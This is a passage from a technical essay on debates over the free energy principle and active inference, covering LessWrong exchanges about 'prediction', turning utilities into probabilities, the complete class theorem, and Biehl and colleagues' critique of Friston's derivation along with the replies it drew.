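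Alexander suspected that the vocabulary was a historical accident. Researchers first used "prediction" and "surprise" to explain how the brain interprets its senses, where the words fit, and kept them when they extended the theory to movement and desire. Replacing "prediction" with "set point" makes the dark room question less awkward, because "set point" doesn't suggest an accurate forecast. It still leaves open where a set point for food comes from.

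Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety and the brain, took the complaint further in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). His example is an old-fashioned thermostat, in which a metal coil moves as the temperature changes and switches on a heater when it passes a certain point. In the vocabulary of active inference, the thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes calls this prediction implicit, unlike the explicit prediction of a supercomputer that forecasts the weather.

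The difference would become obvious if the heater broke on a winter night. The room might cool to 5°C, but the thermostat would keep signaling for heat, still set to 20°C. A forecaster who had predicted 20°C would see the temperature falling and lower the estimate.

Byrnes complains that free-energy writers use "prediction" both for what a thermostat does and for what the human cortex does, and at best separate the two in a caveat. He accepts that the cortex makes explicit predictions about its sensory input and learns from its errors. But he worries that if a thermostat also predicts, the word no longer identifies the cortex's distinctive ability to build complicated models of the world and consult them in making plans.

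He also proposes quizzing people on what happens if the thermostat's mechanism is a little sticky, if the heater can start only once an hour, or if two thermostats control one heater and it runs only when both call for heat. Someone who thinks of the device as a feedback controller can work these out quickly. A sticky mechanism, for instance, switches late in both directions, so the temperature swings more widely. Byrnes bets that people who think of the thermostat as predicting a constant temperature would find the questions much harder, but he doesn't report trying the quiz on anyone.

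Roman Leventov, who defends the FEP on the alignment forums, replied to Byrnes in March 2023 that the complaint about prediction was hard to assess because Byrnes had not defined "explicit" or "implicit". Leventov wondered whether Byrnes meant the philosophical dispute over whether minds contain representations of the world or just act in ways that suit it. If so, Leventov said, there were many papers on the subject, and Byrnes had offered only an intuition.

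The reply is half right. Byrnes does define explicit prediction, as producing a signal now that is optimised to match a different signal that will arrive later. A weather forecast fits this definition, but a thermostat's setting does not. However, he explains implicit prediction only through examples, and does not say how to classify a system that does both. In another of his examples, a cold-blooded lizard that learns to seek warm spots when it is cold implicitly predicts a constant body temperature. Many learning algorithms of the kind he has in mind also estimate future reward, and that estimate would be an explicit prediction inside the same animal. The distinction works best when applied to individual signals, but readers have to work that out for themselves.

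The technical use of "predict" also has defenders. *The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want To Get*, a LessWrong post from 2025, answers Alexander's complaint by separating beliefs about the present from predictions about the future. In its example, a person standing in the cold predicts that they will be comfortable soon, without believing that they are warm now. Given this prediction, their most probable action now is to start walking indoors. If they go in, everything they believed turns out to be true.

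This fits someone who expects to succeed, but people also make predictions they hope will prove wrong. Sun and Firestone describe someone heading out for the night who predicts that they will drink too much and asks friends to keep watch. If predictions worked only by fulfilling themselves, this one should make the person drink more. Byrnes added a similar objection to his post in December 2024, that people can want something without expecting it and vice versa.

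Replacing a word would satisfy Alexander, who thought that "prediction" and "set point" described the same system, but not Byrnes, who argues that the brain uses at least partly different algorithms for learning to predict and learning to act. After a sensory prediction fails, what happens next shows what the right prediction would have been, but after an action fails, nothing shows which action would have worked. Leventov answered that the two processes are worth studying together as well as separately because they are coupled in one brain, and by this stage he and Byrnes were disagreeing about how best to study the brain.

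### Confusing the principle with active inference

The names of the theories also cause confusion. A commenter on Schwarz's post quoted a 2018 interview in which Friston said that he and his colleagues had started calling the free-energy principle "active inference", a name he thought was "slightly less pretentious for non-mathematicians". A reader who followed this usage would have had no separate name for the model of how agents choose what to do, which is also called active inference.

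LessWrong's wiki entry, *Free energy principle*, distinguishes the free energy principle (FEP) from active inference. It describes active inference as a "process theory", a proposal about how a particular kind of system does its minimising, and says that such proposals are falsifiable while the FEP is not. An objection to one may therefore not apply to the other. For example, showing that people don't choose actions by expected free energy would not refute the FEP. A successful active-inference model of some behaviour also does not show that the FEP was needed to find it.

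Leventov, although a defender, thought the papers were partly to blame. In the FEP as Friston and others formulated it in 2022, the path of a system's internal states encodes beliefs about the path of the outside world over the same stretch of time. These are beliefs about what is happening now. Active inference adds beliefs about the future, and Leventov said much of the literature "papers over" this step. He singled out a passage that goes from beliefs about the current state of affairs to the claim that expected free energy intuitively gives the most likely path into the future. He did not find this convincing, though he allowed that his own intuition might be at fault. He also took an experiment in which cultured neurons learned to play Pong as evidence that the step might hold for nervous tissue.

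Leventov found it most coherent to say that the FEP inspired active inference but does not imply it. An agent's preferences, and its tendency to act on them, would then be assumptions of active inference, and nobody should expect the FEP to explain them. He did not think this made active inference worse than its rivals, since reinforcement learning needs the same kind of assumptions.

In the comments on Byrnes's post, people argued past one another as a result. One commenter praised the FEP for recognising that bacteria learn about their environments. Byrnes replied that the FEP doesn't imply this, since it would also apply to an organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings and had no need to learn. He suspected that FEP researchers often add assumptions without saying so. Another commenter told him he was wrong, because under the FEP even a rock "learns" about its environment,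 in that its temperature is an inference about the temperature outside. This commenter added that active inference was a different and more substantial theory, and complained that people hopelessly confuse the two.

Byrnes and this last commenter disagreed less than it appeared. When Byrnes said "learn", he meant that an organism has some machinery for building and storing a model. The commenter meant only that something inside the system comes to correspond to something outside it, as a rock's temperature does. Both could accept that the FEP covers the rock without showing that every organism has the machinery.

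The same confusion affects answers to the dark-room puzzle. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) replied to Sun and Firestone that an agent which minimises expected free energy over the long term will explore, and so will leave the room. The 2025 LessWrong post says almost the reverse, that the FEP concerns only present free energy, so the room's later predictability has no bearing on the choice. In its example, an agent choosing between a dark room and a room containing unknown food goes to the food because it likes food and so already thinks that choice more probable. Both defend "free-energy minimisation" but disagree about which free energy an agent minimises. A critic can therefore accept the answer from Seth and colleagues, which is a claim about active inference, and still think that the FEP alone gives an animal no reason to leave.

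## Goals written as utilities and as probabilities

While trying to understand free energy, Scott Alexander struggled to see how active inference's probability distribution over preferred outcomes could serve as a utility function. He asked on Tumblr which distribution was equal to "maximize paperclips", a stock example of a pointless goal for an AI. He guessed that a world with lots of paperclips might get 100% and a world with none 0%, but did not know what to assign to worlds with 5, 10 or 200.

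Paul Christiano answered in the comments on Alexander's LessWrong post with a single formula:

P(w) ∝ exp(U(w))

Here w is a possible world, U(w) is its utility, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each world is exp(U(w)) divided by Z, the sum of exp(U(w)) over all worlds. In Christiano's illustration, each extra paperclip makes a world 10% more likely. A world with 10 paperclips is then about 1.6 times as probable as one with 5, and a world with 200 is about 73 million times as probable as one with 10. For an agent that wants paperclips more strongly, each one might double the probability, which makes the world with 10 paperclips 32 times as probable as the one with 5.

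That answers Alexander's question in a few lines, so this part of his difficulty was legibility. Free-energy researchers use the same construction. For example, *A formal model of interpersonal inference* turns an agent's returns into prior beliefs with a softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides each result by their total. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) does the reverse and defines the utility of a final state as the logarithm of its prior probability. These utilities are never above zero, which may look odd to someone used to a utility of 10. The sign doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every utility changes neither the agent's choices nor the softmax probabilities.

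The formula gives a probability distribution for the goal only if the total, Z, is finite. If the number of paperclips has no limit, the weights keep growing and Z is infinite.

### Three scores for two actions

Christiano added that maximising expected log probability under this distribution was "exactly the same as" maximising the expectation of U. A commenter called vV_Vv disagreed, giving an example in which the world ends up either in state 0, with utility 0.001, or in state 1, with utility 0. Action A leads to state 0 with probability 0.99, and action B with probability 0.5. Expected utility favours A, by 0.00099 to 0.0005. Christiano's formula gives P as about 0.50025 for state 0 and 0.49975 for state 1. vV_Vv calculated an expected log probability of −2.31 for A and −0.69 for B, which favours B.

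The two commenters were doing different calculations, because "expected log probability under this distribution" is ambiguous. Let Q be the distribution of outcomes that an action produces. Christiano's statement is correct if the agent averages ln P over Q (E_Q[ln P]). Since ln P is U minus a constant, this score ranks actions exactly as expected utility does. vV_Vv averaged ln Q over P instead. A scores badly this way because it hardly ever produces state 1, which has almost half the probability under P.

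vV_Vv knew that swapping the distributions would make A win, but objected that inference does not normally work that way. The objection is fair for ordinary model-fitting, where statisticians average over the data. Variational inference does average over the adjustable distribution, as in the formula for F, but its score also includes that distribution's entropy. The corresponding score for actions is the divergence KL(Q || P), and an agent that minimises it picks B as well. The table gives all three scores for vV_Vv's utility and, for comparison, for two larger ones.

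| Score | U(0) = 0.001 | U(0) = 1 | U(0) = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E_Q[ln P] (higher is better) | A −0.6927, B −0.6931 | A −0.323, B −0.813 | A −0.057, B −2.507 |
| E_P[ln Q] (higher is better) | A −2.306, B −0.693 | A −1.246, B −0.693 | A −0.041, B −0.693 |
| Divergence of Q from P (lower is better) | A 0.637, B 0.000 | A 0.267, B 0.120 | A 0.001, B 1.814 |

A subscript would have cleared up the order of the distributions, but the effect of scale is harder to remove. On E_Q[ln P], A ranks above B at every utility. On the other two scores, B ranks higher until U(0) reaches about 1.75 for E_P[ln Q] and about 1.30 for the divergence. Yet in utility theory, values of 0.001, 1 and 5 all express the same preference, because multiplying every utility by a positive number doesn't change any choice.

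Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, described a typical utility function as giving three outcomes the values 200, 150 and 24. Christiano's formula assigns almost all the probability to the best outcome. Dividing the utilities by 100 changes the probabilities to 56%, 34% and 10%, although an expected-utility maximiser would behave the same way with either set of utilities.

Christiano replied to vV_Vv that behaviour depends on preferences plus a temperature, and that this was what he had meant by wanting something a little or a lot. Researchers often make the temperature explicit with a factor β, so that P(w) ∝ exp(βU(w)). Anyone converting a utility function into probabilities has to choose β, because the utility function doesn't determine it.

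Readers can easily confuse β with γ. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) call β an inverse temperature in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, and Friston and colleagues use the same term for γ, which multiplies an action's whole score, including entropy. Raising β can change which action scores best, as raising U(0) does in the table, whereas raising γ only makes the agent choose the best-scoring action more consistently.

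### What the entropy term changes

Minimising KL(Q || P) is equivalent to maximising expected utility, scaled by β, plus the entropy of the outcomes. When U(0) is 1, A's expected utility is 0.49 higher than B's. But B's outcomes are as uncertain as a coin toss, so their entropy is 0.637 higher than A's, which gives B the higher total. Friston and colleagues call the entropy an "exploration bonus" and say that an agent with weak preferences will try to keep its options open.

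An alignment theorist can follow every step of this and still object that B gives up almost half the chance of the better state. Better notation would not resolve this disagreement, because the agent has a different objective. Christiano accepted that his formulation favoured actions that generate a lot of entropy. He suggested a version with probabilities for whole sequences of actions, which he agreed was less elegant.

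Da Costa and colleagues proved that, as β grows without limit, the plans that minimise the divergence also maximise expected reward, and entropy only breaks ties. In vV_Vv's original example, A overtakes B once β exceeds about 1,300. Even in this limit, the standard active-inference scheme is guaranteed to maximise reward only when planning one step ahead, because it scores a first action partly on later courses of action that the agent would not choose. A recursive version, which assumes that the agent will also choose well later, maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

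The alignment theorist johnswentworth later derived the same relation independently in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). If a code gives preferred worlds short descriptions, maximising expected utility means minimising the average description length, which is the sum of the entropy and the divergence. With U(0) at 1, this sum is 0.056 + 0.267 = 0.323 nats for A and 0.693 + 0.120 = 0.813 nats for B. An expected-utility maximiser therefore favours predictable outcomes as well as outcomes distributed like P, while an agent that minimises only the divergence has no separate reason to favour predictability.

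johnswentworth suspected that Friston already knew the idea. A commenter confirmed it by matching the post's formula to a term in expected free energy. Friston and colleagues had published their decomposition more than seven years earlier, so the post is a fairly clear case of an alignment theorist redoing work that was available in the other literature. It doesn't show whether the writing, the journals or simple lack of interest had kept that work out of view.

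When part of the world is hidden, expected free energy also rewards an agent for the information it expects to gain. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) calls this an especially salient difference from classic planning under uncertainty. Expected-utility maximisers seek information only when it might improve a decision. For the gardener with the vegetables, looking at the grass before deciding whether to water raises expected utility from 5 to 5.65 and gives an expected information gain of about 0.229 nats. If the gardener has already picked the vegetables and has no other use for the answer, looking adds no utility, but the expected information gain is unchanged.

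Some advocates of active inference have overstated this difference. Kuhn's *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) discusses a maze with a reward of 1 in one arm and a penalty of 1 in the other. The agent has two moves, cannot leave an arm after entering it, and can use its first move to check a cue that shows where the reward is. An expected-utility agent that plans both moves will check the cue, because guessing has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, while checking the cue and then collecting the reward has a value of 1. Earlier work had described an expected-utility agent as indifferent to the cue.

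Kuhn's own example of a difference is less convincing, because the two agents in it have different goals. A paraglider can try for a 1 km mountain, with a 0.6 chance of reaching it, or a 1.5 km mountain, with a 0.4 chance. If the attempt fails, the paraglider ends up in a chasm at height zero. Both options average 0.6 km and have the same entropy, so an active-inference agent with preferences based on height is indifferent. A risk-averse expected-utility maximiser, for whom each extra metre matters less, prefers the lower mountain. If the active-inference agent's P came from the risk-averse utility function, the agent would prefer the lower mountain too.

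Kuhn finds an exact match in fully observed problems after adding a cost of deliberation to expected utility and assuming that the resulting preferences do not depend on the action. In partly observed problems, a slight difference remains.

### The appeal to the complete class theorem

jamii, the commenter who had tried to apply the theory to slot machines, asked whether any priors could not be represented as utility functions, or vice versa. Eli Sennesh said no, because the two are "isomorphic, via the Complete Class Theorem". Kokotajlo asked for a source and questioned Sennesh's condition on how fast a utility function could grow. Sennesh then restated the claim for bounded utility functions, which excludes the goal of endless paperclips, and pointed to the Boltzmann distribution, which is Christiano's formula with a temperature.

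Kokotajlo also objected that utility functions are about the world, not about what an agent sees. The distinction matters to alignment theorists because an agent that only wants to see paperclips could be satisfied with a convincing picture of them. Sennesh replied that "I want to see X" had been loose wording for "I want X to happen", and that it was an open research problem how a brain or an AI should turn such a goal into expected observations.

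A commenter called Bird Concept used fruit to illustrate the problem. Someone who values apples at 3 and oranges at 1 just wants apples, not a 75%/25% split. Christiano's formula would give 88% and 12%, but the objection still applies. If this person can set the odds freely, maximising E_Q[ln P] leads to apples every time. Minimising the divergence leads to oranges 12% of the time because of the entropy term, an effect Bird Concept had noticed without using any of the notation.

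Sennesh answered with a bet in which a person starts with an even chance of three apples or one orange and can pay 3 units for each additional expected apple. Sennesh argued that someone who insists on apples alone will overpay. But an expected-utility maximiser with these values would refuse the trade, because they would pay 4.5 units for extra apples worth 4.5 and also lose half an orange on average. In the reply, Sennesh does not explain why anyone should want the split.

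Wald's complete class theorem doesn't explain it either. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) took a measure of the risk from wrong decisions as given and considered every procedure that minimises expected risk under some prior. He proved that, under weak conditions, for any procedure outside this class, some procedure inside it does at least as well whatever the truth is.

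*Complete Class*, a forum post that relates the theorem to MIRI's decision theory, gives an example with two possible worlds. One action is worth 2 in both worlds, another is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, and a third is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. No prior over the worlds would lead a Bayesian to choose the action worth 2. Tossing a fair coin between the other two is worth 5.5 on average in either world, and is a best choice for someone who thinks the worlds equally likely. The theorem guarantees that any rule that no other rule beats is a best choice under some prior. But the payoffs are given as part of the problem, and the proof does not turn them into probabilities. Christiano's formula turns payoffs into probabilities by definition, without needing the theorem.

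Free-energy papers differ in how much they rely on the theorem. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* says only that replacing costs with priors is "related to" it, and notes that different pairs of priors and costs can produce the same decisions. Suppose a second gardener starts with a probability of 0.5 for rain. If it rained, this gardener values leaving the vegetables alone at 6 and watering them at 3; if it did not, the values are 0 and 7. This gardener makes the same choice as the original one after seeing wet grass, after seeing dry grass, and without looking, so their behaviour in this problem cannot show which gardener has which beliefs and wants.

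The same paper also contradicts Sennesh's answer to jamii. It argues that some priors cannot come from a value function of states, because nearly every real movement, such as walking or writing, has a rotational component. An agent that expects to keep circling through the same three places would need to value each place more than the one before, which is impossible. A utility function over whole paths avoids the problem, since it can rank circling above standing still. So Sennesh's claim may be true of paths while the paper's is true of states, but Sennesh did not specify paths or states in the short answer in the comments.

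*Canonical neural networks perform active inference* draws a stronger conclusion from the theorem. It starts from the existence of some generative model and priors that make a network's decisions Bayes-optimal, then equates the network's cost function with variational free energy. Readers who know Wald's version will want to see how the second claim follows, since Bayes-optimal decisions can still depend on a separate loss function. The technical details of the theorem are in the paper's supplement.

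## The central derivation and its changing notation

A reader who accepts the technical sense of "surprise" and can turn utilities into probabilities may still ask why a living thing, or anything else, should minimise free energy. Karl Friston's 2013 paper *Life as We Know It* tried to answer this by deriving free-energy minimisation from the behaviour of noisy systems that have a boundary. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) broke the argument into six steps and checked each one. Their reconstruction gives a good idea of what an outsider had to know and where they could get stuck without having misunderstood anything.

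### Six steps from noise to inference

The starting point is an equation for a system and its surroundings taken together:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x is a list of numbers describing the state of everything in the model, and dx/dt is how fast they change. The flow, f(x), is the part of the change that the current state determines, and ω is random noise. The noise is too jagged for ordinary calculus, so the reader needs the theory of stochastic differential equations. Friston also assumed that the system is ergodic, which means roughly that in the long run it spends a stable share of its time in each region of possible states. Those shares make up the long-run density, which Biehl and colleagues write as p*(x).

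Friston divided x into external coordinates ψ, sensory coordinates s, active coordinates a and internal coordinates λ. (Here ψ is the hidden state and s is closer to an observation, whereas s was the hidden state in the gardener's formula.) He assumed that ψ and s respond directly only to ψ, s and a, while a and λ respond directly only to s, a and λ. The external and internal coordinates therefore affect each other only through s and a.

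The first step rewrites the flow in terms of the long-run density:

f(x) = (Γ + R) ∇ ln p*(x)

The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises most steeply. Γ is a matrix that gives the strength of the noise, and R is an antisymmetric matrix, one that changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped. If ln p* is the height of a hill, Γ moves a walker uphill, towards more probable states, and R moves the walker around the hill at a constant height. Physicists call this sideways part solenoidal flow. For a single coordinate with flow −x and Γ = 1, the long-run density is a bell curve with variance 1, the slope of ln p* is −x, and the formula holds with R = 0. Showing why it holds for larger systems requires the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability density drifts and spreads. Friston treated Γ and R as constants, but Biehl and colleagues point out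 that they can vary from place to place in nonlinear systems.

Next, Friston applied the formula to the internal coordinates alone, and likewise to the active ones:

f_λ = (Γ_λλ + R_λλ) ∇_λ ln p*(s, a, λ)

The subscripts pick out the parts of each matrix and gradient that belong to λ. The external coordinates drop out because f_λ doesn't depend on them, so averaging over them changes nothing. Following this takes multivariable calculus and some practice with block matrices. Friston also dropped other terms without stating an assumption that would remove them. One is R_λs, through which the gradient along s could contribute to the internal flow.

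The third step is the free energy lemma. It introduces a belief q(ψ|λ), a probability distribution over the external coordinates that the internal coordinates encode, and defines a free energy from it:

F(s, a, λ) = −ln p*(s, a, λ) + KL(q(ψ|λ) || p*(ψ|s, a, λ))

This is the gardener's formula with new letters. It is still a surprise plus a divergence from the posterior. According to the lemma, there is some q for which −F can replace ln p* in the equations for the internal and active flows. A reader who has just been following statistical physics now needs to know variational inference.

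In the fourth step, Friston compared the two versions of the flow. They differ only by the divergence, so he concluded that its gradient with respect to a and λ must be zero. In the fifth, he inferred that the divergence is at its minimum and therefore that q equals the posterior. He took this equality to mean that the internal states "appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference".

Biehl and colleagues found that three of these moves fail in general: dropping the extra terms, the lemma itself, and the inference from zero gradients to equality. The last failure is the easiest to check. They described a system in which the four groups interact in a chain, from external to sensory to active to internal. Given s, the posterior for ψ is a bell curve with variance 1 centred on s/2. If q is a bell curve with variance 1 centred on 0 for every λ, the divergence is s²/8. This doesn't depend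 on a or λ, so both gradients are zero everywhere. But when s is 10, the divergence is 12.5, and the belief is centred on 0 while the posterior is centred on 5.

### Two conditions called a Markov blanket

The term "Markov blanket" comes from the study of Bayesian networks, where it refers to statistical independence. Anyone trained in machine learning is likely to have met it there. In the 2013 paper, the condition that went with the term was the rule about influences, under which inside and outside act on each other only through s and a. Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, a long monograph, required something else. There, inside and outside must be independent in the long-run density once s and a are known:

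p*(ψ, λ | s, a) = p*(ψ | s, a) p*(λ | s, a)

Biehl and colleagues showed that neither condition implies the other. In one of their counterexamples, each group is a single variable that returns to zero at rate 1, and every influence the 2013 rule permits has strength −2/3. Neither ψ nor λ directly influences the other, but in the long run they remain correlated after controlling for s and a, with a coefficient of about 0.15 by my calculation from their matrix.

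The reason is that past values of s and a also matter. Suppose two rooms slowly warm or cool towards the temperature of a corridor but are too small to affect it, and the corridor is now at 18°C. If one room is unusually warm, the corridor was probably warmer an hour ago, so the other room is probably warm too. The rooms' temperatures are therefore correlated even when the corridor's present temperature is known.

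Conditional independence also doesn't rule out direct influence. Biehl and colleagues found a system in which ψ and λ influence each other directly, with a strength of about −0.08, but are exactly independent given s and a, because the direct influence happens to cancel the correlation that travels through the boundary.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, explain why someone who knew the term "Markov blanket" from machine learning could go wrong. In a network without loops, a variable's blanket consists of its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects, so one can read it off the diagram. An organism that senses and acts is part of a loop, where this method isn't guaranteed to work. Readers who apply it to the arrow diagrams in free-energy papers may therefore misidentify the blanket.

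Separate names for the two conditions would have prevented this confusion, which could take a newcomer days to resolve. But when both conditions hold together is a hard mathematical question. In a 2020 paper, Parr, Da Costa and Friston added the assumption that there is no solenoidal coupling between the four groups. Biehl and colleagues showed that this turns the groups into a chain in which s has no direct influence on λ, and a has none on ψ, so they doubted that "sensory" and "active" were still suitable names. Aguilera and colleagues studied linear systems with weak interactions and found that the solenoidal coupling between groups disappears only if every influence of one group on another comes with a matching influence in return. They did not expect living things to meet this condition, because living things and their environments affect each other in different ways.

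Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, were more hopeful. They derived the exact conditions under which missing influences lead to independence when the long-run density is Gaussian, and confirmed that independence always follows if there is no solenoidal coupling between groups. They suggested that in large systems with short-range interactions, most of the terms that could prevent independence would be zero. They left to future work whether realistic systems are like this, along with a broader "sparse coupling conjecture" that a missing influence in even one direction is enough for independence in a generic class of systems.

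### The lemma and the heater

Biehl and colleagues disproved the free energy lemma with a system simple enough to follow by hand. All four coordinates return to zero at rate 1, and the only influence between them is that a pushes ψ with strength 1/2. For example, ψ could be the temperature of a room and a the output of a heater, both measured from their usual values. The heater's output wanders at random, and only its own noise affects the internal coordinate.

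Both blanket conditions hold here, and so does the formula from the second step. When the heater's output is a, the room's temperature follows a bell curve centred on a/4 with variance 17/16. The lemma requires a belief q(ψ|λ) whose divergence from this curve does not change with a. But q can depend only on λ, which has no connection with the heater. If q is centred on 0 with the same variance, the divergence is zero when a is 0 and about 0.47 when a is 4. If the heater followed the gradient of F, it would return to its usual output about 6% faster than it does. Centring q elsewhere only changes the value of a at which the divergence is smallest.

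Biehl and colleagues had another counterexample, in which the inside does interact with the boundary and the equations include the terms that Friston had dropped. A defender therefore couldn't dismiss it by saying, as they fairly could of a system whose inside is cut off from everything, that it is no test of a theory of agents. In this counterexample, the equation for the active flow requires the mean of q to change by −53/5 for each unit of λ, but the equation for the internal flow requires it to change by 29/239.

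The disproof assumes that q does not depend on s or a, because the notation omits them. Statisticians often leave the data out when they write a variational belief, and Biehl and colleagues allow that Friston may have been following this custom. If q may depend on s and a, one can set it equal to the posterior, and the lemma becomes trivially true. Readers therefore had to decide whether the omission was an assumption, which would make the lemma false, or only an abbreviation. The custom is harmless when the data stay fixed while a statistician adjusts the belief, but in Friston's system a changes all the time, partly because of λ, so he needed to say whether q depended on s and a.

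Biehl and colleagues left open whether someone could repair the argument, and wrote that the problems they found did not conclusively rule out the general ideas behind it. They also exempted models that assume from the start an agent that minimises free energy. The model jamii had wanted, of a gambler at the slot machines, would be of this kind, so the critique does not apply to it.

### The reply, and the meaning of bold type

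Friston, Da Costa and Parr answered the first version of the critique in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020). They found all of the critique's observations interesting and added that "some are correct and none confound the FEP".

They conceded the point about the blanket, agreeing that neither condition implies the other in general and that the theory applies only where independence holds in a system that also obeys the rule about influences. They acknowledged that the early papers had not made this explicit, which made much of the critique understandable. The founder of the theory thus accepted that readers had lacked a premise they needed. Adding that premise also narrows the claim, because having the right influences is no longer enough for a system to qualify.

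They were less troubled that the divergence between belief and posterior could be large. Adding a constant to a landscape doesn't change its slopes, so the flow stays the same as long as the divergence is roughly equal everywhere. They then offered two ways to read the theory. The first is to stipulate that the belief is the posterior, which makes the inference exact, but then nobody can specify what form the beliefs take. The second is to choose a form, such as a bell curve, and accept that nothing guarantees a constant divergence. On the second reading, they wrote, self-organisation "can always be read as approximating approximate Bayesian inference". That claim is much weaker than having solved the problem of Bayesian inference, and a reader who had objected to the 2013 wording could reasonably feel vindicated.

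Friston and colleagues' answer to the lemma's critics depended on the difference between a plain μ and a bold μ. In the 2019 notation, the plain μ is the internal state (the old λ), and the bold μ is the average internal state over all occasions on which the boundary is in a given state. In the reply, the belief depends on the bold μ. Friston and colleagues said that the critics had ignored this definition and that the derivations concerned could therefore be discounted. But the critics had been examining the 2013 paper, where the belief depends on the internal state itself.

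In their final version, Biehl and colleagues called the bold-type theory a different proposal, to which their technical critique did not apply. But they still found it unclear why the inside, rather than the boundary, should be said to encode the belief. The average internal state is a function of the boundary states s and a, so an observer who knew that function could calculate the average without looking inside. Friston and colleagues compared the averaging to ordinary brain research, in which experimenters average many responses to the same stimulus. Experimenters do measure brains this way, but a brain has to act on each occasion as it comes.

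The heater example shows the effect of changing the definition. Its average internal state is 0 whatever the heater's output, so it cannot represent a room temperature that averages a/4. The newer theory avoids this problem by assuming a function that maps each average internal state to the corresponding average external state. The heater system has no such function, so the theory excludes it.

A newcomer looking for a clean statement in the reply would have met new obstacles. Friston and colleagues used the notation of the 2019 monograph, which they called the most comprehensive treatment available, while noting that it contained at least one technical error. Their own preprint has a sign error. The text multiplies the curvature of the surprise by Q − Γ, where Q is the new name for the solenoidal matrix, but the matrix printed underneath has Γ − Q along its diagonal. Taken literally, the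 printed matrix would push a system away from its usual states instead of pulling it back. A beginner may spend an evening on this error, which an expert corrects without noticing.

### Average flows and moving averages

Aguilera and colleagues found that the bold-type theory was also ambiguous. One of its equations seemed to treat the average flow of a system as the flow of its average. Two of the group, Beren Millidge and Christopher Buckley, had helped write the mathematical reviews that introduced many people to the subject, so they were hardly hostile or unprepared readers.

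The average flow can be very different from the flow at the average of x. Suppose x is 0 or 2 with even odds, and the flow is −x³. The flow is then 0 or −8, so the average flow is −4. The average of x is 1, and the flow there is −1.

This discrepancy disappears with a linear flow such as −x, since both calculations give −1. Aguilera and colleagues still found a mismatch in linear systems because they were comparing the average flow with a different quantity, the rate at which the average itself changes. In the heater example, when the heater's output is 4, the room is on average 1 degree above its usual temperature. It loses heat at rate 1 and gains it at rate 2, so its average flow is +1 and it is warming. Meanwhile, the heater's output tends to fall at rate 4. For any given output, the room's average number of degrees above its usual temperature is a quarter of that output, so this average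 changes at a rate of −1, equal in size to the average flow but opposite in sign.

Aguilera and colleagues derived the same reversal for weakly interacting linear systems in general. When they also removed the solenoidal coupling between groups, as the theory required, the average flow vanished to a first approximation, but the average kept moving. In their simulations, a variable that followed the average flow drifted like a random walk, while the true average did not. They traced the problem to the 2019 monograph and the 2020 paper by Parr and colleagues, which used one symbol for both the average flow and the movement of the average. On a strict reading of those papers, a system's most likely states descend the free energy, while on a relaxed reading only the average flow points that way. Aguilera and colleagues wrote that it was generally hard to tell which reading an author intended.

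In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, a published comment on the paper, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) agreed that the two quantities differ and attributed the confusion to "an unfortunate notational choice" in the 2020 paper. The left-hand side of its equation has a bold η with a dot over it, which looks like the rate of change of the average external state. They would write a plain η inside angle brackets, which means the average of the rate of change. They said that nobody should read the theory in the strict way and that it doesn't need the strict assumption.

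Adding brackets exposes a missing step in the 2020 argument, which the original notation had made look routine. The argument uses the chain rule, the rule for differentiating a function of a function, to carry its result from the outside to the inside. But the chain rule relates the rates at which two averages change, not two average flows. With the brackets in place, the next line no longer follows, and Aguilera and colleagues had to derive a different relation for linear systems.

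They also doubted that the relaxed reading reveals much about what a system does. In their example, two variables spiral in towards a resting point while the average flow suggests movement away from it. *Particular flows and attracting sets* (2022), another of the comments on their paper, reached a similar conclusion and reported that the flow of internal states does not generally point along free energy gradients. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel replied that the principle was never meant to settle whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described as doing so. A reader hoping to use the theory to predict behaviour would probably take this reply as an admission, although the theory's defenders do not.

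### A succession of formulations

By 2022, a reader who had mastered the 2013 paper had much to relearn. The table compares three stages of the derivation and uses Biehl and colleagues' version of the first.

| | 2013 | 2019 | 2022, with paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| External and internal states | ψ and λ | η and μ | η and μ |
| Flow | (Γ + R)∇ ln p | (Q − Γ)∇ℑ | (Q − Γ)∇ℑ − Λ |
| Boundary | A rule about which variables influence which | Independence of inside and outside, given the boundary's present state | Independence given the boundary's whole path |
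| What carries the belief | The internal state | The average internal state for each boundary state | The most likely internal path |

The Gothic letter ℑ stands for surprise, −ln p. Because the gradient now acts on the negative logarithm, Q is the old R with its sign reversed. The states have still other names in papers outside the table. The internal coordinates are labelled r in another paper that Biehl and colleagues examined, and Aguilera and colleagues call them x, which elsewhere denotes the whole system.

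Some of this arose because Friston borrowed from other fields. In a footnote, he described the 2019 monograph as an "autodidactic exercise" in which he tried to adopt the conventions of several fields outside his expertise. The monograph covers quantum, statistical and classical mechanics before it reaches inference. A glossary at the end helps, but some conventions are easy to miss. Round brackets mark the state at one moment, x(τ), and square brackets mark a whole path, x[τ]. Bold type marks "the expected or most likely value". These two values are the same for a bell curve, but if x is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the expected value is 1, which x never takes.

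Other changes improved the mathematics. Friston and colleagues' 2022 restatement, *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, includes a correction term, Λ, shown in the last column. When the solenoidal flow varies from place to place, it can concentrate probability in some regions, and Λ compensates so that the long-run density stays constant. This partly answers Biehl and colleagues' complaint about treating the matrices as constants.

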